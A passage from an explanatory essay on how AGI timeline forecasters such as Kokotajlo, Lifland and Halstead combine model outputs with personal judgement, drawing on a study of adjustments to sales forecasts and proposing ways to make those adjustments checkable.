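Such a preference could easily have affected the forecast, because reasonable-looking values for present uplift and its doubling time give dates from 2027 to 2030. Kokotajlo's three methods roughly agreed with one another, but the three forecasters' final medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Although these medians include the forecasters' final adjustments, the choice of forecaster still seems to matter more than the choice of method.

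Kokotajlo also cited a comparison with *AI 2027* as support. In that scenario, Automated Coder arrives at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 28, giving mid-2027. Kokotajlo also tried 60%, which gives early 2028, and remarked that this converged with the other methods. But 60% was below the group's own August estimate of 70–90%.

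When the AI Futures Project first graded the scenario in February, different ways of averaging gave a pace from 58% to 84%. By the same calculation, 58% gives a date of April 2028 and 84% gives about May 2027. The group preferred the lower averages, which treat each category of prediction as a unit. Because the possible dates span about a year, it isn't hard to find one that agrees with another forecast.

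The agreement is still some evidence. If revenue had implied 2027 and task length 2045, the group would have had to explain the gap, so the methods passed a test they could have failed. A stronger test would give each method to a different team and keep the teams from seeing one another's results. Agreement would then be better evidence about the trends, though the teams would still share the field's common assumptions.

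### Reasons to overrule a model

A forecaster who knows that a model omits something important shouldn't present its output as their own view. The December model, for example, left out AI's help with designing and making chips. Lifland thought this help could speed up progress after Automated Coder, and mainly for that reason he raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of that milestone from 43% to 60%. He could have added chip production to the model, but he would have had to guess most of the inputs.

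New evidence may also be hard to represent in a model. Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric model of 2023, revised his views after METR's report by reasoning through it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two questions that people often conflate. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research much more than he expected. He considers this strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. Whether it would depends on how strong each step of the feedback is.

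Forecasts based on intuition can also be fairly accurate. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. He says he based it almost entirely on intuition. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) says that a reader who didn't know when Kokotajlo wrote the forecast could mistake it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the years since.

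The forecast's clearest errors are about timing. Kokotajlo expected US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that hadn't happened by early 2025.

Scott Alexander had joined Kokotajlo's team by the time he wrote that assessment, so he wasn't an independent judge. Naam, who had less reason to be generous because he thinks the group's present forecasts are badly wrong, also calls its members and other AI forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many of their predictions.

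However, one impressive essay is limited evidence about the method. People remember it because it turned out well, and an overall impression of accuracy is harder to interpret than a score on a fixed list of predictions. The essay also described several years of fairly steady progress, whereas a forecast for 2027 has to predict what happens when AI does much of the research, which nobody has experienced.

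### Reasons to distrust the adjustment

Two well-informed people can use their judgement to draw opposite conclusions from the same month's evidence. In November 2026, Lifland's group moved its forecasts to much earlier dates because of METR's report, while Naam came to distrust such forecasts because of data from OpenAI and Google. They disagree mainly about which data to trust, and a model cannot resolve that disagreement.

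Forecasters can also underreact and then overreact. Mowshowitz, who thought many of the November revisions were overdue, worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. If people delay revising their forecasts for fear of looking extreme and then all revise them after one prominent report, their agreement is weak evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people raising these alarms as a small world, which makes shared errors more likely.

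Some of the evidence behind a judgement may also be secret. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that private information was pushing him towards earlier dates, and the November forecasts relied on METR's redacted report. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed far more and better concrete evidence.

A forecaster who adjusts by feel can also easily count the same thing twice. Halstead considered making his date later because unreliable AI might hold back automation, but noticed that unreliability had already reduced the uplift he was extrapolating. Unreliability should affect the forecast again only if it becomes a bigger obstacle than before.

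### What happens when people adjust sales forecasts

Companies that forecast demand face the same choice between a calculation and a person's opinion, and they find out much sooner which was better. Software predicts each product's sales from past sales, and planners then change many of the predictions by hand, perhaps because they know a promotion is coming.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. They compared both the software's forecast and the planner's adjusted one with what happened. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies.

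Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. This is probably because planners make large changes when they know something definite and small ones when a number just looks wrong to them. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggested a bias towards optimism.

The best lesson for AGI forecasters is probably to ask whether an adjustment uses information the model lacks. Lifland's point about chip production adds such information, as does a planner's knowledge of a promotion. Kokotajlo's one-month change in August 2026 looks more like the small adjustments that often made forecasts worse, although a month hardly matters in a forecast this uncertain. The optimism finding is harder to apply because many people who forecast early AGI dread it.

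The comparison has a serious limit, because demand planners get frequent feedback. They learn within weeks or months how much customers bought, and they forecast many products repeatedly, so they can discover that they usually forecast too high. An AGI forecaster can revise a date every quarter for years without finding out whether any of those dates was right. The study shows that informed people can improve on a calculation when conditions for learning are good, but it can't show that AGI forecasters have learned when to do so.

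### Making judgement easier to check

The simplest improvement is to record the model's forecast separately from the final one. If Automated Coder arrives before about autumn 2031, the model's late-2030 median from December 2025 will have been closer than Lifland's final forecast of mid-2032. That would be only one comparison, but forecasters could collect many more by recording both forecasts for quantities they can check within months, such as revenue and time horizons. They could then see whether their adjustments usually make the forecasts more accurate.

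Forecasters can also turn an adjustment into a rule that others can apply. Halstead did this for the time between Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. To allow for AI's help with hardware, he capped that time at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability in each simulation. The numbers are guesses, but a critic can replace them and see how the result changes.

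Stating in advance what would count as evidence is also useful. Kokotajlo listed what would count for him in December 2025, and much of that list can now be compared with events.

| What he said he would watch | How he expected to react | What happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends, especially time horizons | Earlier dates if they kept their pace or sped up; he thought a slowdown within two years more likely than not | METR's horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months |
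| AI revenue in 2026 | Earlier dates if it grew fourfold or more, later if it only doubled or less | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate had grown more than fourfold by the end of October |
| Coding uplift | New inputs, or a new model, once there was a reliable trend | The group gave uplift the most weight in August, though the trend came mostly from staff surveys |

He moved his dates earlier, as he had said he should under these conditions. But he hadn't said how much earlier, so nobody can tell whether he overreacted. He could have written, for example, that fourfold revenue growth would move his median six months earlier, and then explained any larger change.

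In the same post, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to shorten his timelines within a few months, once he knew more about his private information. He did shorten them, but a forecaster who expects to change his estimate in a particular direction should normally change it immediately. For example, a forecaster who thinks he will soon raise a 50% probability to either 55% or 65%, with both equally likely, should already be at 60%.

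All of this works better when forecasters define their milestones precisely and also make forecasts for the years before them. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 at all, but wished it had defined the prediction more precisely and said what should happen before then.

Written predictions can expose errors long before AGI arrives. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster checks his expectations about easy-to-verify software tasks. He had thought AI's 50% time horizon would be about four times as long on these tasks as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. His earlier predictions made the mistake clear, and he used it to revise how fast he expected AI to improve that year.
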